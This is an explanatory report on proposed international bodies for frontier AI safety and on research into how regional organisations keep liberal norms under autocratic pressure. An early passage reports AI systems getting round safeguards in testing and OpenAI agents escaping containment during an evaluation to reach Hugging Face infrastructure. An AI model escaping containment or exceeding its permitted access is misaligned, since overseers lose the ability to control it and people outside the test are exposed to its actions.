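# What keeps international bodies committed to their norms, and whether it could protect safety commitments in a body for frontier AI

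## The international bodies proposed for frontier AI and what it means to keep a safety norm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, called developers, build these systems. Most developers are based in the United States and China, and each is subject to the law and government of its home state. For some other dangerous technologies, states have set up international organisations with their own inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states do with nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does similar work for toxic chemicals. No such organisation exists for frontier AI.

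In 2026 heads of government, scientists and several developers called for an international body for frontier AI, or for steps towards one. Such a body would face pressure from governments and companies that sometimes want weaker rules than its founders wrote. Other international organisations have faced this pressure for decades, with varying success, and their record is the nearest thing to evidence on whether an AI body could keep its safety commitments once keeping them required sacrifices.

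### The Finnish-Norwegian statement

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round safeguards in testing and gained access to outside computer systems. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, published in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes such an incident, in which AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models.

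The statement contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that sets standards, enables verification and convenes states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need extra measures. A common example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon.

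The statement is cautiously worded. It refers to exploring an institution, which is less than founding one. The institution could enable verification without employing inspectors, for example by certifying national ones. A power to convene states would let it call a meeting, but those attending would decide what to do about a dangerous model. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the statement is not binding and does not found an agency, specify thresholds or set up a testing regime.

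Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty states and the European Commission. Finland had two signatories, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, as well as Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which the usual democracy indices class as autocracies. By late November the count had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whose figures appear in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Britain, France, the United States and China were not on the first list. The absence of the United States and China matters far more, because most frontier developers work there.

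The United States is absent because it objects to a multilateral body, though it is open to some forms of coordination. The day after the launch, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that Washington would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The same month, Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a mechanism for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications, a plan that Cyprus Mail described in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

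China's position is less clear. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that when the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, the Chinese side argued for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the American representative spoke against shifting responsibility to international organisations. But China also did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian statement.

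### What developers and scientists asked for

Three months earlier, OpenAI had asked for more than the leaders who signed in September. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation that helps coordinate the leading AI efforts to reduce catastrophic risk (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One purpose would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep pace. Altman and Pachocki did not say who would belong to the organisation, who would decide when to slow down, or what would happen to a developer that carried on regardless.

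Press reports paired this with a call from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes Anthropic only on the pace of development, saying that slowing down "would likely be a good thing", if it were possible. That falls short of proposing a body that could order a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer at the Security Council meeting in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier capabilities.

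Altman asked the same meeting for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argued that no country can contain the risks alone. He said states therefore need a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and agreements that promote AI that is safe by design. Without a common definition, a body that collected incident reports would be comparing different things.

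A company that asks for a body to restrain every developer would give up less than if it restrained itself alone, because its rivals would have to slow down as well. Altman and Pachocki gave nearly this reason when they wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. This is a good argument for having a body, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on developers' support for one. The same incentives would probably bear on the body after it was founded, and a developer that welcomed it at first might later lobby it.

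### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting of about fifty participants in Paris and by video. They included leaders of eight other countries, Bessent, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and three other companies. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Security, which the French presidency described as the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

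According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), governments, developers and researchers committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. Evaluators would look mainly at malicious use, including cyberattacks and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and at scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promised to disclose the known risks of their systems, make it easier for independent experts to evaluate them, create ways to interrupt a model's operation and strengthen their internal oversight. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

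This is much more specific than the September statement, and developers signed it. On a new body, the signatories agreed only to study a mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews (2026) observed that the French communiqué included no timetable or system of sanctions. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first states to sign. Britain, Japan and the United States took part in the talks but are not on that list. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

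Macron gave that figure in a video message to the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. At the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. As allAfrica (2026) reported the proposal, states would agree on safety measures, model testing, standards and minimum transparency, and independent evaluators would oversee the most advanced systems. Countries without the means to do this would get help.

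Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The hosts also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

The organisers had deliberately set modest aims. Gill said beforehand that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. The envoy told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the purpose was to make national approaches stronger and more compatible "without imposing a single model". Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

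Two speakers at Bridgetown proposed enforcement through trade. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they gain access to markets. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every sale of an AI system to give the buyer the right to switch it off. Either idea could in principle work without American or Chinese consent, since importing countries control their own markets. Neither is yet a rule in the documents from Paris or Bridgetown.

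Five days after the September statement, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards and the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update reported that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. The Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026 to build political support ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. An informal plenary is a discussion, so it will not directly create a body.

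On 25 November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved a different text on the non-military uses of AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), reported 47 abstentions, while CNews reported 42. Russia drafted the text, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The United States and the European Union objected. The full Assembly will consider it in December.

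As of early December 2026, no state or company has given an international body any binding power over frontier AI. The proposals differ mostly in what the body would do. The September signatories want one that sets standards and calls meetings, OpenAI's leaders want one that could help slow development, and Guterres wants a framework that national authorities would carry out.

### Norms, mandates and commitments

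A norm is a shared standard of how states, companies or organisations ought to behave. An AI safety norm is one meant to prevent serious harm from AI, and the one that recurs in nearly all these proposals is independent testing before release. A norm can exist without an organisation, but an organisation gives it a written text, a staff and a forum where those who break it have to answer for doing so.

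What an organisation may do about a norm depends on its mandate, the tasks and powers its members have given it. States argue over mandates because doing so can settle a matter before anyone discusses its substance. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs. The United States voted against, and its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The panel only writes scientific assessments, and a body with the power to verify anything inside a developer's offices would face a stronger version of the same objection.

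The secretariat is an organisation's permanent staff, led by a secretary-general or director-general. Member states take the formal decisions, usually at meetings some months apart. Between meetings, the secretariat drafts the documents, runs any inspections, and chooses which problems to raise with the members.

Organisations commit themselves to norms in two ways. A declaratory commitment is a public statement that the organisation upholds the norm, with no action attached. A substantive commitment ties the norm to a concrete action, policy or feature of the organisation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, contains an example of each. Lehane's statement that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress" is declaratory, because it requires no particular act and no act would clearly breach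 it. Lehane also reported that OpenAI had introduced a mandatory evaluation of its Astra model's alignment, meaning whether the model does what people intend, before wider use inside the company. This commitment is substantive, because an outsider with access to the records could check whether the model went through the evaluation before more staff used it.

However, a substantive rule is not necessarily permanent. OpenAI wrote that rule for itself and can withdraw it. The two kinds are also not always easy to tell apart. The developers' promise in Paris to make independent evaluation easier names an action, but it sets no date or minimum level of access, so it would be difficult to catch anyone breaking it.

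A norm may also be formally in force but constrain none of its adopters, because of how they worded it or apply it. Such a norm is a hollow commitment. The resolution that Russia drafted provides that human rights should be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Few observers of Russia or North Korea would expect that provision to change what either government does with AI at home, and the resolution does not cover military uses. The number of organisations that have adopted a safety norm is therefore a poor guide to how many keep it.

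### How a body can lose a norm

The most straightforward way to abandon a norm is formal repeal, in which the members vote to remove it. Repeal leaves a record and requires whatever majority the founding rules set, so states that want to drop a norm have reason to look for a less visible way.

Under silent non-use, a rule stays in force but nobody applies it. Suppose states had founded the institution that the Finnish-Norwegian signatories want, and a model then crossed one of its capability thresholds. If the secretariat judged the evidence inconclusive and called no meeting, the threshold would remain in the text but have no effect. Renaming does change the text, but only slightly. A unit for safety becomes a unit for measurement or innovation, and after a few years its staff do what the new name describes. The change can be harmless, which can be judged only from the unit's later work.

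A body can also keep its rules but lose the people or money that support them. A new head may have other priorities. Guterres, who spent years pressing for global governance of AI, leaves office on 31 December 2026, five weeks after asking for a framework that states are supposed to finish within a year. His successor will inherit the request but have no duty to pursue it. Funding is just as vulnerable. The United States has sharply cut its contributions to the UN, and the fund for AI capacity that Guterres proposed, with a target of roughly three billion dollars in initial pledges, had no named donors after Bridgetown.

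Refused access is likely to be a particular danger for a frontier AI body, because evaluators cannot test a model they cannot reach. The developer may refuse access, citing trade secrets or security, or its home state may block it. In June 2026, Biometric Update reported, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The directive arose from a reported way around the models' safeguards and had nothing to do with international inspection, but a government that can cut off a company's foreign customers could presumably cut off a foreign evaluator too.

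Finally, members can leave, as the United States has left several UN agencies. Companies can also leave when their participation is voluntary, as it is under the Paris Call. Even the threat of leaving may lead the other members to soften a norm, if the norm would achieve little without the participant making the threat. In a frontier AI body, that participant would be the United States, China, or one of perhaps half a dozen developers.

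### Three sources of protection

According to research on existing international organisations, three factors help them keep a norm under pressure. The institutional factor is protection by the organisation's formal rules, such as its mandate, voting rules and powers, which can make a norm hard to remove or ignore. The entrepreneurial factor is protection by people inside the organisation, above all its head, who defend the norm when members would rather drop it. The organisational factor is protection by surrounding organisations that hold the same norm, and does not refer to the body's own internal structure.

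These three factors might protect against different losses described above, though this is a guess. A demanding voting rule should slow a repeal but do little to stop a norm from quietly going unused. A stubborn director-general looks like a better remedy for that. The statistical evidence for the factors comes from regional organisations with autocratic members, and no known study tests them on a body for AI, so applying the evidence to such a body is an inference.

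## Regional organisations with autocratic members, 1980 to 2019

Many regional organisations have committed themselves to democracy, human rights and the rule of law even though autocracies make up much of their membership. Autocratic governments have an obvious reason to want these norms weakened, so these organisations show what can happen to a norm when powerful members dislike it. In *Against the Tide*, Lenz and Schmidtke (2025) followed 28 regional organisations from 1980 to 2019 and tested the institutional, entrepreneurial and organisational factors on the same data. The sample includes the European Union, the African Union and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and nearly every state in the world belongs to at least one of the 28. Lenz and Schmidtke presented the paper at a conference at Harvard University in January 2025.

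### Why a norm might outlast its supporters

The simplest expectation is that as autocracies in an organisation grow richer and more influential, they press for different language and different work, and the organisation soon complies. Lenz and Schmidtke call this the decline thesis. They contrast it with resilience, a term from ecology for a system's capacity to persist after its surroundings have changed. On this view, an organisation can take years to adjust to its members because its rules, staff and neighbours slow the change.

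The case for the institutional factor is that a founding treaty can bind governments to a norm they later want to abandon. The people who write the treaty know that later governments may want something else, and that they themselves may be tempted to give up the norm when it becomes hard to keep. Once the norm is in the treaty, a government that dislikes it must either assemble the majority for an amendment or justify its conduct in the treaty's own terms. The norm may therefore survive among members who would never agree to it today.

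The entrepreneurial factor comes from research on norm entrepreneurs, people who persuade states to adopt a new norm. Lenz and Schmidtke suggest that the same skills help defend an existing one. A secretariat gives its head expert staff, information and regular contact with governments, which help even a secretary-general with few formal powers. Staff also tend to believe in the organisation's purpose, and some will resist members who want to abandon it.

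The organisational factor comes from sociology. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations doing similar work come to resemble each other, partly because newcomers copy whatever looks legitimate. Once most of them have settled on the same norms, an organisation that departs from them has more to lose. It should therefore be harder for an organisation to stop speaking up for human rights when all those around it do so.

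### Measuring commitment

Lenz and Schmidtke measured commitment by what organisations publish about themselves. For each year, they took the secretariat's annual report and the final communiqué of the meeting of heads of state and government, where both existed, and selected 16 to 28 paragraphs from the opening pages of each. This gave 32,675 paragraphs covering 974 organisation-years (one organisation in one year). Four trained researchers coded the paragraphs by hand.

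The coder looked for statements that praised the organisation as a whole or described what it stands for, and recorded a declaratory commitment when a statement did so by appealing to democracy, human rights or the rule of law. If the paragraph also mentioned something the organisation had done or built to advance the norm, the coder recorded a substantive commitment as well. On average, an organisation made 2.5 declaratory commitments a year, of which 1.2 were also substantive.

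The bar for a substantive commitment is fairly low, since a commemorative day counts as much as a court. In 2016 the leaders of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) set aside 16 January each year as a Human Rights Day, which is substantive. In 2015 the Caribbean Community wrote that it had "an abiding respect for human rights", which is only declaratory.

There are still good reasons to take such statements seriously. An organisation has limited space in its opening pages and uses it for what it most wants readers to notice. Member states generally have to approve the annual reports, so an autocratic government had a chance to remove sentences it disliked. The coders also agreed with each other reasonably well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for whether a statement cited a concrete action and 0.67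 for which norm it invoked. The coders sorted norms into 31 categories, so agreement on whether a norm was liberal at all was probably higher.

The bigger difficulty is that an organisation can keep describing itself in the same words while doing less and less. Jonas Willibald Schmid, in Democracy Without Borders' *How the rise of autocracies is reshaping global governance*, calls this institutional drift. His example is the UN Human Rights Council. Its mandate has not changed, but more autocratic and backsliding states have joined, and the share of members willing to vote to condemn violations has fallen steadily since 2006. This resembles the silent non-use described in the previous section. A count of liberal statements in annual reports could miss this drift entirely and so make the organisation look more resilient than it was.

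### Measuring the pressure and the three factors

Autocratic power is the share of an organisation's combined member GDP that comes from autocracies. It runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.46. The Central African Economic and Monetary Union scored 1 throughout. Lenz and Schmidtke identified autocracies using ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that scores political systems based on the judgements of country experts. A matching measure, nationalist populist power, is the share of GDP that comes from long-established democracies with a nationalist populist party in government.

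To measure the institutional factor, the coders applied their scheme to each organisation's mandate and counted the liberal statements in it. Scores range from 0 to 23, with a mean of 3.9, and change only when the members revise the mandate. The count records how often a treaty mentions a norm but does not cover voting rules or enforcement powers, which are the focus of much of the theory.

Lenz and Schmidtke measured the entrepreneurial factor with V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the secretary-general's home country, assuming that people absorb the political values they grow up with. The mean is 0.43. This measure is a crude guide to an individual, since a dissident from a dictatorship would score lower than a timid official from Norway. Member states also choose the secretary-general, usually from one of their own countries, so the score partly reflects who has influence in the organisation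 rather than anything the secretary-general does.

The organisational factor is the average number of liberal commitments made by the other organisations in the same macro-region (Africa, Asia, the Americas or Europe), and its mean is 2.4. The measure assumes that organisations look mainly to their geographical neighbours, which is plausible for ASEAN or ECOWAS. A global body has no region, so anyone applying the idea to it must first decide which organisations count as its neighbours.

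### Why a count model with fixed effects

Lenz and Schmidtke used negative binomial regression to model the number of statements, which is often zero and cannot be negative. A straight-line regression could predict negative numbers. The usual alternative, a Poisson model, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but here the variance was about four times the mean for substantive commitments and five times for declaratory ones. Negative binomial regression allows for this extra spread. They also adjusted for the number of paragraphs coded each year, so that longer documents would not make an organisation look more committed.

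Fixed effects give every organisation its own baseline, so the model mostly compares an organisation with itself in other years. This matters because organisations differ for reasons of history and purpose unrelated to recent changes in them. The Council of Europe, for example, talks about human rights far more than the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries does. The model also relates each year's commitments to the previous year's conditions, which lowers the risk of mistaking an effect for a cause.

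The fixed effects do not account for changes that affected every organisation at once, and there was a very large one between 1985 and 1999, when the average number of declaratory commitments rose from 0.4 to 3.3 a year and the average number of substantive commitments from 0.17 to 1.5. The Cold War ended in those years, and *The End of Autocratic Norm Adaptation* recounts how the United States and the European Union promoted democracy through diplomacy, economic policy and conditions for EU membership. Many countries became democracies in the same period. The published models do not adjust for calendar year, so these common changes may explain some of the apparent effect of falling autocratic power.

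### Autocracies weaken commitment, and the populist result is uninformative

Autocratic power has a coefficient of -1.136 for substantive commitments, with a standard error of 0.322. Because the model works in logarithms, an organisation that went from no autocratic power to complete autocratic power would be expected to make e^-1.136, or about 0.32, times as many substantive commitments, a fall of 68 per cent. Hardly any organisation changes that much, but a rise of 0.1 in the autocratic share of GDP goes with a drop of about 11 per cent. The coefficient for declaratory commitments is -0.988.

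When Lenz and Schmidtke repeated the analysis for each of the three norms separately, autocratic power clearly reduced commitments to democracy and substantive commitments to the rule of law, but had no significant effect on either kind of commitment to human rights. Perhaps autocratic members weaken only the norms that threaten them. Competitive elections can remove an autocrat, whereas "human rights" is broad enough to cover economic and social rights that an autocratic government may be happy to endorse.

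Despite this pressure, the overall level of commitment held up. In 2019, 17 of the 28 organisations made at least as many declaratory commitments as in 2000, and 18 were as committed on the substantive measure. Individual organisations followed different paths. ASEAN's commitments grew steadily from a low base, while those of the Andean Community rose and then fell back. Substantive commitments slipped a little in the last decade of the data, while declaratory ones did not, which fits the idea that organisations give up promises that are harder to keep before easier ones.

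Nationalist populist power had no significant effect. Its coefficient for substantive commitments is 0.561, with a standard error of 0.576. The data are too limited to support Lenz and Schmidtke's conclusion that observers may have overstated the threat from populists in established democracies. Populist power averaged only 0.017 across the sample, so most organisations had almost none in most years. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -0.57 to 1.69, so a full shift to populist power could cut commitments by 43 per cent or multiply them by five.

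The highest populist score is 0.65, for the Organization of American States in 2019. The United States and Canada are that organisation's only members on the paper's list of long-established democracies, so the score must reflect the first Trump administration. The main estimates exclude this observation because they relate commitments to the previous year's conditions and the data stop in 2019. With a two-year lag, the populist coefficient for substantive commitments becomes significantly positive, and there is no obvious explanation for this result.

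By contrast, *Contesting the liberal international order from within* (Salo, Sinkkonen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most severe challenge to that order now comes from political actors inside liberal democracies. *The West Must Act Decisively* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) draws on research into the first Trump administration's disputes with international institutions. It concludes that other Western governments had to accommodate some American demands and resist others to keep cooperation going. A powerful democracy can also put pressure on an organisation through money or threats to leave, which may not appear in the opening pages of an annual report. The study of annual reports therefore offers little guidance on what happens to a norm when the United States opposes it.

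### How far each factor offsets autocratic power

To test the three factors, Lenz and Schmidtke let the effect of autocratic power vary with the strength of each one. For substantive commitments in an organisation whose mandate contains *m* liberal statements, the effect is

effect of autocratic power = -0.782 + 0.105*m*

At *m* = 2 this equals -0.572, so going from no autocratic power to complete autocratic power multiplies expected commitments by e to the power of -0.572, or about 0.56, a loss of 44 per cent. Each further liberal statement in the mandate makes the loss smaller, until the two terms cancel out near *m* = 7.4 and autocratic power has no effect. At *m* = 12 the effect is 0.478, so the same change raises expected commitments by a factor of 1.6.

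The effect can be calculated the same way for the other factors. If *s* is the democracy score of the secretary-general's home country, the effect is -1.485 + 2.137*s*, which is zero near *s* = 0.69. It multiplies commitments by 0.35 at *s* = 0.2 and by 1.25 at *s* = 0.8. If *r* is the average number of commitments among neighbouring organisations, the effect is -1.224 + 0.382*r*, which is zero near *r* = 3.2. It multiplies commitments by 0.43 at *r* = 1 and by 2.0 at *r* = 5.

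| Factor | Measure | Mean | Multiplier at the mean | Break-even, substantive | Break-even, declaratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Liberal statements in the mandate (0 to 23) | 3.9 | 0.69 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| Entrepreneurial | Democracy score of the head's home country (0.02 to 0.88) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Organisational | Average commitments of neighbouring organisations (0 to 11) | 2.4 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

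*Calculated from the coefficients and averages in Lenz and Schmidtke. The multiplier is the change in expected substantive commitments when autocratic power goes from 0 to 1.*

At average values, none of the factors cancels the effect of autocratic power. An organisation with a typical mandate, head or neighbourhood still loses between a quarter and nearly half of its expected substantive commitments. To be fully protected, an organisation must be well above average on at least one factor. The study did not estimate all three interactions in a single model, so it cannot show whether two moderately strong factors protect an organisation as much as one very strong factor.

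The break-even points are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mandate interaction runs from about 0.02 to 0.19. If the true value were at the bottom of that range and the other coefficient were unchanged, no mandate in the sample would contain enough liberal statements to offset autocratic power. The uncertainty is just as serious for the secretary-general.

The estimate for secretaries-general has a further problem. No autocracy has a liberal democracy score near the break-even point of 0.69, so an organisation made up entirely of autocracies could not reach it by choosing a head from among its members. The protection can work only where at least one fairly liberal state remains a member and its candidate gets the job. A small democracy could supply such a head in an organisation where autocracies hold most of the GDP, and such cases presumably explain the result.

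The rise in commitments with autocratic power above the break-even points is harder to explain, because the theory predicts only that the factors blunt the pressure. Defenders of a norm may speak up more when they feel threatened. Autocratic members may also find liberal language useful for their reputation, in which case some of the extra commitments are hollow. Or the rise may come from the model itself, which requires the effect of autocratic power to change in a straight line as a factor gets stronger.

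### Which result is firmest

The organisational factor has the strongest statistical support. Its interaction with autocratic power remains significant in separate tests for democracy, the rule of law and human rights, for both kinds of commitment, and with a two-year lag. The result also holds with a different measure, the number of organisations in the region with a liberal mandate.

However, this factor is also the one whose result is most likely to have been distorted by the common wave of liberalisation in the 1990s. If all the organisations in a region became more liberal for the same outside reason, each would appear to follow its neighbours even if none paid attention to the others. Adjusting for the calendar year would help to separate the influence of neighbours from that of the shared cause.

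The institutional result is the least robust. With a two-year lag, the interaction between autocratic power and the mandate score is no longer significant for either kind of commitment. For declaratory commitments, it also loses significance once Lenz and Schmidtke adjust for years in which they could find only one of the two documents. For human rights, it disappears, and the estimate has the opposite sign to the one expected. Liberal mandates are also not adopted at random. Members that have just agreed to add liberal language to their treaty probably favour liberal norms at the time, and their annual reports would reflect this with or without the treaty.

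The evidence for the institutional factor is stronger on a different measure. Lenz and Schmidtke also checked whether an organisation had formal responsibility for a liberal policy area such as human rights or non-discrimination. Complete autocratic power multiplied expected substantive commitments by 0.44 in organisations without such a responsibility and by 1.2 in organisations with one. Formal responsibility may protect a norm better than repeated mentions of it, perhaps because responsibility comes with staff and a budget.

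One of Lenz and Schmidtke's robustness checks should not count as evidence. They report that their results hold when they identify autocracies with Polity5 instead of V-Dem, but the numbers in the tables for that check are identical to those in the main tables, including the measures of fit. Two datasets that classify countries differently would almost never produce identical estimates, so the appendix probably reprints the original results by mistake.

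### What makes an organisation adopt a norm

Keeping a norm differs from adopting it, but research on adoption helps show how much the commitments are worth. In *Why International Organizations Commit to Liberal Norms*, Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2020) examined 18 organisations, six of them global, between 1980 and 2015. They searched about 45,000 policy decisions for eight norms, including gender equality, sustainable development and the responsibility to protect populations from mass atrocities.

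They distinguished recognising a norm from committing to it more strictly than Lenz and Schmidtke did. Under their definitions, an organisation recognised a norm when its main decision-making body first mentioned it, and committed to the norm only when that body adopted a full policy devoted to it. The UN General Assembly first mentioned sustainable development in 1980, in a resolution about something else, and adopted a policy with provisions for carrying it out in 1992. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation mentioned sustainable development in a communiqué in 1998 but had not adopted a policy on it by 2015.

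Democratic membership strongly predicted full policies. Over 30 years, an organisation whose membership was one standard deviation more democratic than average had a 29.6 per cent chance of committing to a given norm, against 3 per cent for one equally far below average. Democratic membership made no significant difference to whether an organisation merely mentioned a norm. Autocracies seem willing to let an organisation talk about a liberal norm as long as no programme follows. This supports the finding that autocratic power reduces commitment, using a measure that is much harder to satisfy with words.

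The two studies disagree about the organisational factor. Tallberg and colleagues found that a norm's popularity among other organisations in the region made an organisation more likely to mention it, but had practically no effect on whether it adopted a full policy. Popularity among organisations worldwide was a slightly better predictor, reaching statistical significance in two of three models. Lenz and Schmidtke, by contrast, found that liberal neighbours protect substantive commitments too.

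Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between adopting a norm and keeping it, but more of it probably comes from the different measures. A sentence in an annual report that cites a Human Rights Day counts as substantive under Lenz and Schmidtke's rules, but it would fall far short of a full policy. Tallberg and colleagues also allowed for differences between years, so a trend shared across organisations was less likely to mislead them. The safest reading is that neighbouring organisations help to keep an organisation referring to a norm, with much weaker evidence that they keep the norm in force.

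Organisations also adopted full policies more often when they could decide by majority vote and when members had delegated real powers, such as setting the agenda, to the secretariat. Access for campaign groups appeared to help as well, though Tallberg and colleagues could not fully separate its effect from that of delegation because the same organisations tend to have both. Larger staffs and budgets were associated with fewer commitments. The delegation result suggests that the entrepreneurial factor depends on a secretary-general having powers as well as convictions. The secretariat of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, for example, has very few powers, and the organisation has committed to few of the eight norms.

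Majority voting lets supporters adopt a norm over the objections of a minority, but a hostile majority could later use the same rule to remove it. Tallberg and colleagues raise a related possibility, that permissive rules in organisations with less democratic members may favour people promoting illiberal norms. The rules that help an organisation adopt a norm may therefore differ from those that help it keep one.

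### Hollow commitments

Regional organisations with mostly autocratic members have also formally adopted liberal norms. Between 1945 and 2015, 76 regional organisations adopted more than 285 formal mandates on good governance, which includes democracy, human rights, transparency and action against corruption. The 48 organisations with an autocratic majority averaged about four mandates each, slightly more than the average of three for democratic organisations.

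The share of autocracies among members still made a difference. Organisations in which autocracies had only a bare majority adopted about four mandates, while almost wholly autocratic ones adopted fewer than two. Aid from the European Union made a larger difference. Organisations whose members received little of it adopted about two mandates, while those whose members depended on it heavily adopted more than twelve. American aid had a much weaker association with adoption. Organisations evidently adopted many of these norms because of support from foreign donors, which none of the three factors covers.

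Autocratic governments also limited the burden of adopting norms by aiming them at others. A mandate can apply to an organisation's own members or to outsiders, for example by setting out a common position towards other countries. The more autocratic an organisation was, the more its mandates focused on outsiders. In 2020 the African Union adopted a common position on recovering stolen assets, under the heading of good governance. It addresses a real grievance, but its demands fall mainly on the foreign governments and banks that hold the money.

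Outward-facing mandates, which do not apply to an organisation's own members, are hollow commitments, but they made up only 23 per cent of mandates across all 76 organisations in 2015. The more autocratic organisations avoided vaguer norms such as transparency as well as free elections, although they might have been expected to prefer the vaguer ones.

Hollow commitments cast some doubt on whether the mandate score measures protection. Two treaties with ten liberal statements each would get the same score, even if one bound its own members and the other only urged liberal norms on non-members. Similarly, a body for frontier AI could list many safety norms in its charter but apply them only to developers outside its member states, and a count of the norms would not show this.

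### How autocracies could still win

Lenz and Schmidtke expect that, despite the three factors, organisations will eventually settle into a less liberal state if their autocratic members keep gaining power. For this to happen, a coalition of autocracies would have to redesign the organisation, install a less liberal secretary-general and senior staff, and either change the neighbouring organisations or defy them.

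Replacing the head is the easiest of these, since it faces the lowest formal barriers and the opportunity arises with every appointment. Amending a founding treaty usually takes more than a simple majority and attracts attention. Changing a whole region's organisations requires influence in each of them. The paper's main explanation for why liberal norms have lasted as well as they have is that the full programme is likely to take considerable time and skill.

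Institutional drift suggests a quicker way to weaken a norm than rewriting it. The members of the Human Rights Council were able to condemn fewer violations without changing its mandate. According to Democracy Without Borders, illiberal governments do this by building coalitions, presenting civil and political rights as Western interference, and using consensus and veto rules to delay scrutiny. A consensus rule thus protects the text of a norm but lets any single member block its use.

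Autocratic pressure on regional organisations has grown since the data end in 2019. Autocracies produced nearly half of world GDP in 2022, about double their share in the 1990s, according to The Globalist's *The Global Authoritarian Alliance* (2026). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More Autocracies Worldwide*, which summarises the German foundation's 2026 index of political and economic change, classifies 56 per cent of the 137 countries assessed as autocracies. The main model predicts about 15 per cent fewer substantive commitments if autocratic power in a regional organisation rises from 0.46, the sample average, to 0.6.

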